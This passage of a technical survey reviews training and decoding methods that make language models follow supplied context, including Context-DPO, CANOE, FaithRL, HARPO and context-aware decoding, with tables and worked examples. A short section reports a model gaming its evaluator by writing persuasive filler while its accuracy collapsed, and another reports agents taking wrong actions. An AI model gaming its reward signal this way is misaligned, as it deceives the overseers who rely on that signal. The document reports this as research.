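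The remedy was to store the quantities and prices but not the total, which the model can recalculate. This restored the correct answer within the same length limit, whereas adding neutral text to the original note did not. When a language model wrote the notes from a single instruction, the correction succeeded in 49% to 88% of cases with a weak model and in up to 100% with a leading one. The method fails when the source material is too long to fit in the note.

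The same problem can lead agents to take wrong actions. Kwon tested models with a lossy memory on a benchmark of agents that use software tools. When the models could pass the case to someone else, leading models took the wrong action at most 7% of the time, but open models and GPT-4o-mini still did so in 78% to 96% of cases. When Kwon removed that option, three of the four leading models also took the wrong action, and the fourth, Claude Opus 4.8, refused.

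## Which training methods make models more faithful to their context?

HistAlign and the copy head train a model to use a separate copying mechanism. Other methods change only the training loss, the examples or the rewards. Several make models follow a supplied passage much more often when the answer is a name or a date. The gains in summaries and other long texts are smaller and harder to interpret, partly because a model can become more faithful just by copying more. Some methods also make models decline to answer too often or do worse on other tasks.

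### Discouraging repetition in open-ended text

Ordinary training doesn't target any particular mistake. Welleck and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added a penalty for repeated words:

$$L_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \alpha \sum_{w \in \mathcal{C}_t} \log\big(1 - p(w \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the correct next token, $\mathcal{C}_t$ contains the other tokens that have already occurred, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the text "The cat sat on the" should continue with "mat". If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, the penalty adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, it adds only 0.01. The model can still learn to repeat a character's name, because the penalty never applies to the correct token. Another version penalizes phrases that the model repeats in its own continuations, so the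 model also trains on text it generated. The method greatly reduced the loops that greedy decoding and beam search produce.

Su and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, attributed repetition to hidden states that are too similar. For each pair of tokens in a text, their loss adds

$$\max\big(0,\; \rho - 1 + \cos(h_i, h_j)\big)$$

When $\rho$ is 0.5, a pair adds to the loss only if its cosine similarity is above 0.5. Raters preferred texts from models trained with this loss and decoded with a new rule, contrastive search. Later that year, Su and Collier found that contrastive search worked well in most models without this training, so the loss may contribute little.

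Neither loss depends on whether a continuation agrees with the story so far, so a model could do well on both and still bring a dead character back to life.

### Better examples for summaries

Loss truncation, from *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020), removes some of the reference summaries that train models to add unsupported facts. After some ordinary training, it ignores the examples on which the model has the highest loss, on the assumption that many of them are faulty. In a test on news headlines, raters judged its output more factual than the baselines' output.

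This assumption can fail, as the election-year example shows. In that example, 60% of the references add a year, and a model that can't predict which of three years will appear learns to give each a probability of 0.2. The loss on this choice is then 1.61 for a reference with a year and 0.92 for one without, so truncation removes the unfaithful references first. But if the model has memorized the right years, the loss for a reference with a year is only 0.51, and truncation removes the faithful references first. Truncation targets additions that the model can't predict, so it can miss unsupported additions that the model predicts well.

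Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, instead showed the model what an unfaithful summary looks like. For each article, they collected faithful summaries, including paraphrases of the reference, and unfaithful ones, made for example by swapping names. For every pair of faithful summaries $i$ and $j$, they added the loss

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_k)/\tau)}$$

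Each $h$ is the model's vector for a summary, $k$ runs over all the other summaries of the article, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. The loss falls as the vectors for faithful summaries become more similar to each other and less similar to those for unfaithful ones. On XSum and CNN/DailyMail, training with this loss produced more factual summaries than unlikelihood training, according to an automatic metric based on questions and answers.

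Gains like these may come largely from copying, as Ladhak and colleagues found for two published methods. They also trained a selector that chooses, for each article, the summary that copies least while staying faithful. In human evaluations on two datasets, its summaries were more faithful than the ordinary model's and copied less, so models can become more faithful without copying more.

### Passages that contradict stored knowledge

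In question answering, researchers can train a model to rely on a passage by altering the passage to contradict the answer the model has memorized. *DisentQA* (Neeman et al., 2022) used these altered passages to train a model to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. Asked about the museum leaflet, such a model would answer 1968 from the leaflet and 1969 from memory. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Daliang Li et al., 2022) added irrelevant passages, for which the model had to answer from memory. This training made models better at using relevant passages and ignoring irrelevant ones, whereas making the model larger did not reliably improve either ability.

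*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also trained models on the answers to avoid. One of its passages describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and names Željko Komšić as the US president. The question is who leads the country where Moore holds citizenship. The faithful response uses the passage to reach Komšić, while the "stubborn" response, the one to avoid, uses real-world facts to reach Charles III.

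Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_f \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_f \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_s \mid x)} \right)$$

Here $x$ is the passage and question, $y_f$ is the faithful response, and $y_s$ is the stubborn one. The model in training is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a copy from before training. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of the faithful response and halves that of the stubborn one, the loss falls to 0.22.

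The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer to questions with one false fact. The prompt in the third column presents the passage as someone's opinion and tells the model to follow it. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the faithful responses.

| Model | Untrained | Special prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
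| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

Training on both responses in each pair worked far better than training on the faithful ones alone. But the pairs came from the same benchmark as the test questions, so the table doesn't show whether the models learned to use context in general.

### How CANOE rewards long answers

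*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents CANOE, a method meant to improve faithfulness in short answers and long texts together. It uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can calculate by comparing the model's answer with a known one.

The training set has 10,000 questions and needs no human annotation. Si and colleagues took facts from the database Wikidata, such as that Super Mario comes from Japan, and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question about each, with the answer taken directly from the database. In 2,000 questions the passage states the answer plainly, and in another 2,000 the model has to combine several facts. A further 1,000 mix passages on different subjects. The remaining 5,000 use false facts, so a model that answers from memory gets them wrong.

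For each question, the model writes seven responses. Each contains some reasoning, a long answer in full sentences and a short answer of a few words. A response can earn three points:

$$r = r_{\text{short}} + r_{\text{long}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

A response earns one point if its short answer exactly matches the correct one and another if it uses the required format. To judge the long answer, the program replaces the original passage with it and asks the model the question again. The long answer earns a point if the model then gives the correct short answer. For example, the long answer "Super Mario originated from Japan" contains enough information for the model to answer "Japan".

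Training compares the responses with each other, using a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two responses earn 3 points and five earn 1, their advantages are about 1.6 and −0.6. Training makes the first two more probable and the other five less probable.

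The reward for long answers was essential. When Si and colleagues rewarded only short answers, the model learned to copy a few words from the passage whatever the task. Asked to summarize an article about friends who rescued a comedy club, it wrote "Comedy clubs". GPT-4o's rating of the model's long texts fell from 64.3 before training to 23.5, compared with 79.7 for full CANOE. Si and colleagues didn't report a faithfulness score for this version because a two-word summary contains almost nothing that could be unfaithful.

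But the test for long answers is indirect. "Super Mario originated from Japan and first appeared in 1975" would earn full marks even if the passage gave no date, because the model could still answer "Japan" from that sentence. An answer that copied the whole passage would also pass. Si and colleagues tried a length-based reward to prevent copying, but it made no significant difference to performance.

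### How far CANOE's gains transfer

Si and colleagues tested CANOE on 11 tasks and trained a Context-DPO model for comparison. The table gives percentages for Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. In the three long-text tasks, a response counts as faithful only if the detector MiniCheck finds no unsupported statement in it. In the other tasks, the score is the share of responses that contain the correct answer.

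| Task | Untrained | Context-DPO | CANOE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, false passages | 58.2 | 72.9 | 80.9 | 42.7 |
| FiQA, true passages | 59.3 | 59.5 | 84.9 | 79.6 |
| Natural Questions, altered passages | 45.2 | 62.3 | 73.4 | 55.9 |
| FaithEval, false passages | 52.0 | 37.5 | 74.6 | 47.5 |
| Retrieved passages, average of four tasks | 44.8 | 43.8 | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| Summaries (XSum) | 64.2 | 65.2 | 74.4 | 80.7 |
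| Simplified text (WikiLarge) | 77.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 | 88.1 |
| Long answers (CLAPNQ) | 58.5 | 59.1 | 64.9 | 70.3 |

Context-DPO raised scores on two of the three tests with false passages but lowered them on the third, FaithEval, which is multiple-choice. It barely changed the long texts. CANOE improved results on every task, including kinds unlike its training questions. The model's scores on questions without a passage stayed about the same, so CANOE doesn't seem to have damaged its stored knowledge.

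Si and colleagues stress that their small model beats GPT-4o on average. This advantage comes entirely from the first four tests in the table, in which the passage always contains the answer. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did better on retrieved passages and on all three long-text tasks. ConFiQA and FiQA also use the same kinds of facts, from the same database, as CANOE's training questions.

The paper's headline gain of 22.6 points is also inflated, because short answers count only if they match the reference exactly. On FiQA, which accounts for almost 40% of that gain, exact matches rose from 11% to 83%, mostly because the model learned to answer in a few words. If longer answers that contain the correct one also count, the average gain is 16.2 points. Some of that may be due to prompting, because the trained model kept its training prompt, which asks for reasoning first, while the other models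 received different prompts.

Si and colleagues replaced the false passages with true ones to see what the false ones contributed. Faithfulness in long texts fell from 74.6% to 69.7%, which removed more than half of the gain from training. Exact matches in short answers fell from 67.7% to 62.6%, still far above the untrained model's 36.3%. Replacing only the mixed passages, a tenth of the data, lowered the scores almost as much, so passages that contradict stored knowledge aren't the only difficult ones that help.

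CANOE's summaries may be more faithful partly because they copy more from the source text. Si and colleagues didn't compare them with summaries from a model that copies equally often. The better quality ratings show that CANOE's summaries aren't just fragments, but a fluent summary can still consist largely of copied sentences.

SCOPE teaches a model to prefer faithful texts for one particular task. After SCOPE training on XSum, a summarization dataset, Qwen2.5 7B's share of faithful summaries rose from 63% to 68%, but its accuracy on ConFiQA fell from 61% to 48%.

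### Faithful answers from unfaithful reasoning

A reward for the final answer can also reinforce mistakes in the reasoning before it. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this in small reasoning models in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*. On questions about news articles, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave a faithful answer 67% of the time, but its reasoning was entirely faithful in only 6% of responses. Many of the unfaithful sentences were irrelevant to the answer, and 39% of responses had no errors in the steps that mattered most.

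Nie and colleagues argue that such errors are harmful even when the answer is correct. They had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the points the DeepSeek model had misread, and the model answered 59% of them unfaithfully. That figure somewhat overstates the danger, because they chose the question that caused the most errors from five candidates.

The training method FaithRL uses the detector HHEM to check every sentence of the model's reasoning against the passage. If the final answer is wrong, the whole response gets a reward of −1. If it is right, each faithful sentence gets 1 and each unfaithful one gets −1. FaithRL also cuts the reasoning just before the first unfaithful sentence and has the model continue from there. If the third sentence misreads the passage, for example, the original and the new version share the first two sentences, so training can attribute any difference in reward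 to what came afterwards.

The table compares FaithRL with training that rewards only correct answers. Each cell gives the percentage of faithful answers, then the average word overlap with the correct answers (F1), over five sets of questions.

| Model | Untrained | Reward for the answer only | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2, 44.9 | 77.3, 38.7 | 79.8, 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3, 60.2 | 80.0, 63.7 | 83.5, 65.1 |
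| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1, 69.3 | 81.8, 69.9 | 91.5, 73.7 |

Rewarding only the answer lowered Qwen3-1.7B's faithfulness by 8 points, although its F1 score rose slightly. The same training made the DeepSeek model's answers more faithful but its reasoning less faithful. FaithRL also reduced unfaithful reasoning, cutting the share of unfaithful sentences in the reasoning behind the DeepSeek model's correct answers on news articles from 21% to 8%.

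Most of the test questions came from datasets that weren't used in training, so the improvement transferred to new sources. Restarting the reasoning mattered most. Without it, the DeepSeek model's faithfulness was 67.2%, barely above the untrained model's. But the gains on the larger Qwen model were small, and Nie and colleagues didn't test large models.

Rewarding faithful sentences also encouraged models to write true but useless ones. Nie and colleagues therefore penalized sentences that closely resembled earlier reasoning steps. This penalty doesn't compare sentences with the passage, so a model could still earn rewards by restating the passage one sentence at a time.

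### Rewards that depend on how good the model already is

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, describe a different method with the same name. It also rewards individual steps, and it lets the model decline to answer. The rewards depend on how often the model was correct ($x_0$) and how often it hallucinated ($y_0$) before training:

$$r = \begin{cases} +y_0 & \text{for a correct response} \\ 0 & \text{for declining an answerable question} \\ -x_0 & \text{for a hallucinated answer} \end{cases}$$

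Declining counts as correct if the documents don't contain the answer. When they do, a model with a probability $p$ of being right expects $p\,y_0 - (1-p)\,x_0$ from answering, so it should answer if

$$p > \frac{x_0}{x_0+y_0}$$

This amounts to the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, with a confidence threshold that depends on the model's record. A model that was correct 60% of the time and hallucinated 30% of the time has a threshold of 0.67. If those figures are reversed, the threshold is 0.33. Gui and colleagues intend weaker models to have lower thresholds so that they improve their accuracy first, but this also gives the models that hallucinate most the strongest encouragement to guess.

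A verifier checks whether each reasoning step relies on the documents that the question requires. Training then reinforces supported steps more than unsupported ones when the response succeeds, and penalizes unsupported steps more when it fails. This prevents a model from getting full credit for true but irrelevant statements.

On three sets of questions that require several documents to answer, the method lowered hallucination by an average of 4.7 points compared with earlier reinforcement learning methods and raised correct responses by 1.6 points. Accuracy also rose by about 11 points on maths problems that weren't part of the training. The method requires a record of which documents support each answer, which research datasets include but ordinary document collections don't.

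### A model's judgment as the reward

When there are no reference answers to train on, a model can supply the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) ask an evaluator model general questions about each response, such as whether the context supports the answer even if the answer seems factually wrong. The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigns to "yes", so a probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives −2.3.

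Researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B on 1,600 questions from eight datasets. One version earned rewards only for exactly matching the correct answer, while the other also earned rewards from the model acting as its own evaluator. Neither version was trained on FaithEval.

| Test | Untrained | Exact match | Exact match and evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEval, false passages | 28.2 | 61.8 | 70.4 |
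| Average over the eight training datasets | 32.8 | 62.1 | 57.0 |

The evaluator's reward improved faithfulness to false passages by almost 9 points but lowered exact matches by 5. Most of that loss came from DROP, a dataset whose questions often require arithmetic on facts from a passage. Accuracy on DROP was 51% with exact-match training but 24% with the evaluator's reward. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that models can become more faithful without labelled answers, but the version they tested on FaithEval used the labels too.

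A model can also learn to fool its evaluator. In a longer experiment on maths problems, the evaluator's reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Showing the evaluator the true answer in 1% of cases largely prevented this, but using four evaluators did not.

*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method meant to improve faithfulness without making models worse at creative writing. A reward model trained on human annotations marks the hallucinated parts of a response and scores the quality of its writing. If nothing is marked, the response earns 1 point plus a reward for its writing. Otherwise, it loses points in proportion to the share of its text that is marked, however well it is written. For example, a 200-character response with 50 characters marked gets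 −0.25.

The table shows the effect on Qwen3-4B. The first two result columns give hallucination rates, so lower is better. The others give scores for creative writing and for difficult general requests.

| Training | Summaries | Answers from documents | Creative writing | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 3.3 | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.7 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
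| Writing reward only | 24.3 | 2.7 | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of both rewards | 3.7 | 0.9 | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| HARPO | 1.1 | 1.0 | 27.5 | 12.4 |

Training with only the faithfulness reward nearly halved the creative writing score, and training with only the writing reward more than tripled the hallucination rate in summaries. HARPO avoided both problems, but the reward model used to train it also measured its hallucination rates, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. In a separate test, that model detected only 61% of the summaries in which people had found hallucinations. Training can therefore favour errors that the reward model misses, and the reported rates would omit them too. The writing scores should also be read with caution, because the reward model was trained on data from the benchmark that supplied the writing test.

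The order of training made a large difference. HARPO begins with 95% creative writing and ends with 5%. With the order reversed, the creative writing score rose to 34.3, but the hallucination rate in summaries was 9.6%, higher than before any training. Later training can evidently undo earlier gains in faithfulness.

### Teaching models when to abstain

Most of these methods teach a model to use evidence that is present. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to recognize when evidence is missing, using questions like those in PFaithBench. When the context was sufficient, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. When it was insufficient, an abstention scored 1 and any answer −1.

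The choice of examples could make this training backfire. In one version, all the sufficient contexts came from questions that require several passages, and all the insufficient ones came from questions about a single passage. A second version reversed this. A third used both kinds of question and paired each question with a sufficient and an insufficient context. Each cell in the table gives the rate of over-answering, then over-abstention, for Llama 3.1 8B.

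| Training examples | Test on several passages | Test on a single passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6, 6.5 | 45.4, 6.0 |
| Sufficient: several passages. Insufficient: single passage | 63.4, 2.6 | 1.4, 61.7 |
| Sufficient: single passage. Insufficient: several passages | 3.3, 95.6 | 83.2, 1.1 |
| Matched pairs | 18.1, 10.6 | 13.7, 7.7 |

With the mismatched examples, the model learned to decide whether to answer from the type of question instead of checking for evidence. The effect was milder in Qwen3-4B. This shortcut works perfectly on the training data, so testing only on similar data wouldn't reveal it. With matched pairs, the type of question no longer indicates whether to answer, so the model has to read the context.

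The improvement from matched pairs partly transferred to false contexts, which weren't in the training data. Llama's strict accuracy on them rose from 19% to 42%. But when the false context was sufficient to answer the question, Llama still answered correctly less than half the time, so learning when to abstain doesn't fully teach a model to accept evidence that contradicts its memory.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of training examples with sufficient contexts. As that share rose, models over-answered more and over-abstained less. Models trained only on insufficient contexts always abstained, and both Llama models trained only on sufficient ones always answered. Strict accuracy was highest when the two kinds were about evenly split. But the benchmark also contains equal numbers of both, so a system whose documents nearly always contain the answer might do better with a different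 mix.

The training data probably also contained many faulty examples. Human checkers rejected 24% of the rewritten single passages for the test set, but nobody checked those used for training, so training may sometimes have penalized the model for a correct, supported answer.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training didn't harm general abilities. That is true of Llama 3.1 8B, whose scores with matched pairs mostly stayed the same or rose. Qwen3-4B gained about a point on following instructions but lost 4 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many fields, and 3 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

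## Can decoding strengthen the context, and when does that do harm?

A decoding rule can make a model rely more on its context without changing the model's weights. Several rules do this by computing each prediction twice, once with the full context and once with some of it removed, and then exaggerating the difference. In current models, this helps most when a passage contradicts what the model has stored. It can also turn correct answers into wrong ones, and it makes the model more likely to follow a false passage.

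### Boosting distant words

Whitammer, Wang and Jojic (2021), in *Coherence boosting*, compare a model's predictions from the full context with its predictions from a shortened one. In one of their examples, a speaker introduces herself as Natasha, is later asked for her name again, and replies "My name is". The chatbot model DialoGPT gave "Natasha" a probability of 1.7%, just below "Alex" at 1.9%. With the shortened context, the probability of "Natasha" was 0.0042%. The introduction had therefore made the name about 400 times as probable, but that still wasn't enough to put it first. Boosting exaggerates this effect:

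$$P(w) \propto \frac{P_{\text{full}}(w)^{1.5}}{P_{\text{short}}(w)^{0.5}}$$

"Natasha" then has a probability of 20.5% and "Alex" 2.2%.

The method raised the accuracy of a GPT-2 model with 350 million parameters from 57% to 74% on LAMBADA, where the last word of a passage depends on distant text. The best exponent for the shortened context shrank from 0.6 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 in the largest GPT-3, which suggests that larger models need less correction.

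Whitammer and colleagues also looked for neglect of distant words in generated text. They counted tokens that GPT-2 Large gave a probability of at least 20% when it had the full context but less than 5% when it had only the previous 20 tokens. Such tokens made up 4.03% of human web text, 3.62% of text from nucleus sampling and 3.95% of text from nucleus sampling with mild boosting. But sampling at a temperature of 0.9 without boosting gave 4.15%, about as close to the human figure, so the shortage under nucleus sampling is partly due to the decoding rule. The count doesn't measure whether a text contradicts itself. In conversations, strong boosting made replies more relevant but more likely to be ungrammatical or contain invented words.

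### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding (CAD), from Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, applies the same idea to a supplied document. The score of each token becomes

$$s(w) = (1+a)\,s_{\text{with}}(w) - a\,s_{\text{without}}(w)$$

Here $s_{\text{with}}$ and $s_{\text{without}}$ are the model's logits with and without the document, and $a$ sets the strength. This amounts to adding $a$ times the token's pointwise mutual information with the document.

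Suppose a model reads the museum leaflet that dates the Moon landing to 1968. With the leaflet, "1968" scores 1.0 and "1969" scores 1.5, so the model still answers from memory. Without the leaflet, the scores are −1 and 2. CAD changes the score of "1968" to 1 + 2$a$ and that of "1969" to 1.5 − 0.5$a$, so the leaflet's answer scores higher once $a$ exceeds 0.2. If these are the only two options, the probability of "1968" rises from 38% under ordinary decoding to 68% when $a$ is 0.5.

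Shi and colleagues set $a$ to 0.5 for summaries and 1 for knowledge conflicts. The table shows scores without and with CAD for two models of the time. FactKB is an automatic measure of factual consistency, and the other rows show the percentage of answers that exactly match the expected answer.

| Test | LLaMA 30B | FLAN-T5 11B |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries (FactKB) | 76.8 → 87.8 | 90.4 → 93.1 |
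| XSum summaries (FactKB) | 47.7 → 66.4 | 29.8 → 35.0 |
| Passages with replaced answers (NQ-Swap) | 9.6 → 37.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 |
| Sayings with unusual endings (MemoTrap) | 25.8 → 50.6 | 82.0 → 88.7 |
| Original passages (Natural Questions) | 23.8 → 34.0 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

The gains were much smaller in FLAN-T5, which had been tuned to follow instructions. It even did slightly worse on the original passages, which Shi and colleagues attribute to its training on that dataset.

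Some of the improvement in summaries may come from less random sampling rather than better use of the article, because CAD with $a$ = 0.5 also multiplies the logits by 1.5. If the predictions without the article were completely flat, this would be the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.67. The main comparison used ordinary nucleus sampling, so it can't separate the effect of less random sampling from that of better use of the article. It also doesn't control for copying. The results on altered passages are stronger evidence because those tests used greedy decoding, where temperature doesn't affect the answer.

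### Why CAD can spoil a correct answer

CAD changes nothing if the document has no effect on the model's predictions. It can do harm when the document raises the probability of a wrong answer without making it the most probable one. Suppose a corrected leaflet gives 1969 as the date of the landing but also mentions that the museum opened in 1976. With the leaflet, "1969" scores 3 and "1976" scores 2. Without it, they score 3 and 0.5. The leaflet doesn't raise the score of "1969" because the model had already learned that date in training. Ordinary decoding gives the right answer, but CAD with $a$ = 1 leaves "1969" at 3 and raises "1976" to 3.5, which makes the wrong answer the most probable.

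Later methods adjust the strength at each token. *AdaCAD* (2024) sets $a$ to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, which measures how much they differ on a scale from 0 to 1. COIECD, from *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024), favours the context for tokens where it seems to conflict with stored knowledge, and relies more on stored knowledge for the rest. *CoCoA* (2025) also accounts for the model's confidence.

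In the example with the museum's opening date, the divergence is about 0.05, so AdaCAD would keep the correct answer. But in the earlier example, where the leaflet says 1968, the divergence is about 0.13, below the 0.2 needed, so AdaCAD would still answer 1969. So a cautious rule can avoid damage but miss the conflicts it was meant to resolve.

*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in six models, four of them from the Qwen3 family. The table gives average scores on passages with false answers and on ordinary passages, which generally agreed with the models' knowledge. NWCAD and AoR are newer methods, described below.

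| Decoding | False passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens processed, relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| COIECD | 68.0 | 72.8 | 1.18 |
| NWCAD | 60.6 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| AoR | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

On ordinary passages, CAD replaced 12% of the correct answers from ordinary sampling with wrong ones. Among correct answers that appeared in the passage, it did so more often when the model gave the answer a higher probability without the passage, as expected from the 1969 example.

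Accept-or-Repair (AoR), Lee and colleagues' method, first samples an answer normally and keeps it if its words occur in the passage. Otherwise, it tries CAD and then a similar contrast with a prompt that tells the model to ignore the passage. It also rejects any replacement that repeats the model's answer from memory when the passage favours another. On ordinary passages, the method turned only 4 of 24,639 correct answers into wrong ones.

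Much of AoR's advantage comes from checking the answer and trying again. When Lee and colleagues replaced the contrastive repairs with ordinary samples, AoR lost 3 to 4 points of its 7.4-point average gain. The check is crude, since "1976" also occurs in the corrected leaflet and would pass. It suits short answers copied from a passage better than summaries, because good summaries often use words that their source doesn't.

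CAD can do far more damage than these averages show. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied it with $a$ = 1 to base models, which had no instruction tuning. Exact matches on Natural Questions fell from 32% to 15% for Llama 3 8B and from 60% to 22% for Qwen2.5 7B, even though the passages were correct.

Many of these failures concerned the form of the answer. Llama continued past the answer "Sudan" to copy a whole sentence about pyramids. Qwen shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", and Mistral 7B sometimes wrote rows of underscores. CAD exaggerates any effect of the passage, including small effects on whether the model ends its answer. Lee and colleagues found smaller losses, probably because they used instruction-tuned models, chose the strength of CAD on separate questions and gave partial credit for overlapping words.

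### Gains in longer texts

CAD still helps at least one fairly recent model with summaries. In *SFAD* (Chen, Wang and Hu, 2026), CAD raised Qwen3-14B's automatic faithfulness score from 73 to 84 on XSum and from 60 to 83 on TofuEval, another summarization test. The improvement was much smaller for long answers to questions, between 0.5 and 2.2 points on three datasets. Exact matches fell on three sets of short questions, including from 54% to 41% on TriviaQA.

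*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach and adds a bonus to the score of every token that occurs in the source. The bonus can be fixed or grow with the difference between the model's predictions with and without the source. A third version gives larger bonuses to tokens that receive more attention or are closer in meaning to the rest of the source.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B and shows the second version of the boosting method. Figures for the question-answering tests are percentages of correct answers.

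| Test | CAD | AdaCAD | Context-Fidelity Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries (FactKB) | 94.6 | 87.7 | 97.2 |
| XSum summaries (FactKB) | 45.8 | 42.8 | 66.9 |
| Passages that agree with stored knowledge | 66.8 | 48.4 | 73.1 |
| Passages with replaced answers (NQ-Swap) | 58.5 | 86.5 | 34.9 |

Boosting did best on summaries and on passages that agreed with the model, but it did far worse than AdaCAD when the passage and the model disagreed. One likely reason is that boosting doesn't lower the score of a memorized answer. If the memorized "1969" leads the passage's "1968" by 3 points, a bonus of 2 for "1968" still leaves "1969" ahead.

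In a human evaluation on 200 examples, raters gave the third version's outputs an average of 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 4.03 for AdaCAD and 3.82 for CAD. But the main tables leave out ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much any of the methods improved on it. The models date from 2023 and 2024. The bonus is designed to reward copying, and it does so whether or not the copied words are correctly related to one another. The headline that described Bosnian Muslims as postponed used mostly source words, so boosting them could have made it more likely.

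### What the second prediction costs

Estimates of CAD's overhead vary because researchers measure different things. Lee and colleagues count the tokens the model processes, which rise by only 18% because the second prompt leaves out the long passage. Chen and colleagues measure time, which matters more to someone waiting for an answer, and find that CAD takes twice as long as ordinary decoding, while AdaCAD and COIECD take 2.15 to 2.45 times as long.

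Chen and colleagues' method, SFAD, avoids the delay with a small model trained to follow documents. The small model drafts several tokens at a time for the large model to check. If the small model is confident and their predictions differ strongly, SFAD raises the scores of the small model's preferred tokens. SFAD took 15% to 22% less time than ordinary decoding and matched or beat CAD's faithfulness scores on every summary and long-answer test, but it requires training the small model first.

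Context-Fidelity Boosting with a fixed bonus needs no second prediction and took 1.4 seconds per CNN/DailyMail summary. The version that uses attention took 10.4 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the overhead is minimal.

All these methods need a model's token scores or internal states, so outsiders usually can't apply them to the leading commercial models. Whether those models would benefit is therefore an open question.

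### Amplifying a false context

Every remedy that increases reliance on context assumes that the context deserves it. Jiang and colleagues show what happens otherwise by writing CAD and its successors as one formula:

$$P(w) \propto P_{\text{without}}(w)^{1-\tau}\, P_{\text{with}}(w)^{\tau}$$

When $\tau$ is 0, the model ignores the document, and when it's 1, decoding is ordinary. CAD uses $\tau = 1 + a$. In the example of the false leaflet, the score of "1968" minus that of "1969" is −3 + 2.5$\tau$, which is positive when $\tau$ is above 1.2. CAD then makes the answer faithful to the leaflet by replacing the true date, 1969, with the false one, 1968.

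Models often follow false documents even without CAD. Jiang and colleagues selected questions that each model could answer from memory, then supplied a false passage. Four base models gave the correct answer 1% to 5% of the time with ordinary greedy decoding, and less than 1% with CAD.

Their own method, Adaptive Regime Routing, compares the highest token probability with and without the passage. If the passage makes the model more confident, the method strengthens its influence; otherwise it moves the prediction back towards the model's memory. When the passage was false, this raised correct answers to between 16% and 33%, so most answers were still wrong. The abstract describes no loss on correct passages, but exact matches for Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary Natural Questions fell from 60% to 48%. Confidence is also an imperfect guide to truth, because a clearly worded falsehood can make a model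 very confident.

In *ClashEval*, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o usually gave up a correct stored answer when the document was wrong. It made the opposite error far less often, keeping its stored answer just 4% of the time when only the document was right. A method that increased its reliance on documents would therefore have had few errors to correct.

Wu and colleagues also tried generating an answer with and without the document, then choosing the one whose tokens have the higher average probability. Answers with a document tend to have high probabilities whether or not they are right, so a second version compares each answer's probability with those of other answers generated the same way. This version raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 75%, but the rate of wrongly keeping the stored answer also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5% on the paper's overall measure. Wu and colleagues point out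 that their dataset contains far more false documents than a real system would receive, so the correction could do harm in ordinary use.

### Asking the model to weigh the source

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, propose "situated faithfulness" as a better goal. A model should give the correct answer whether its context is true or false. The score is the average of its accuracy in these two conditions:

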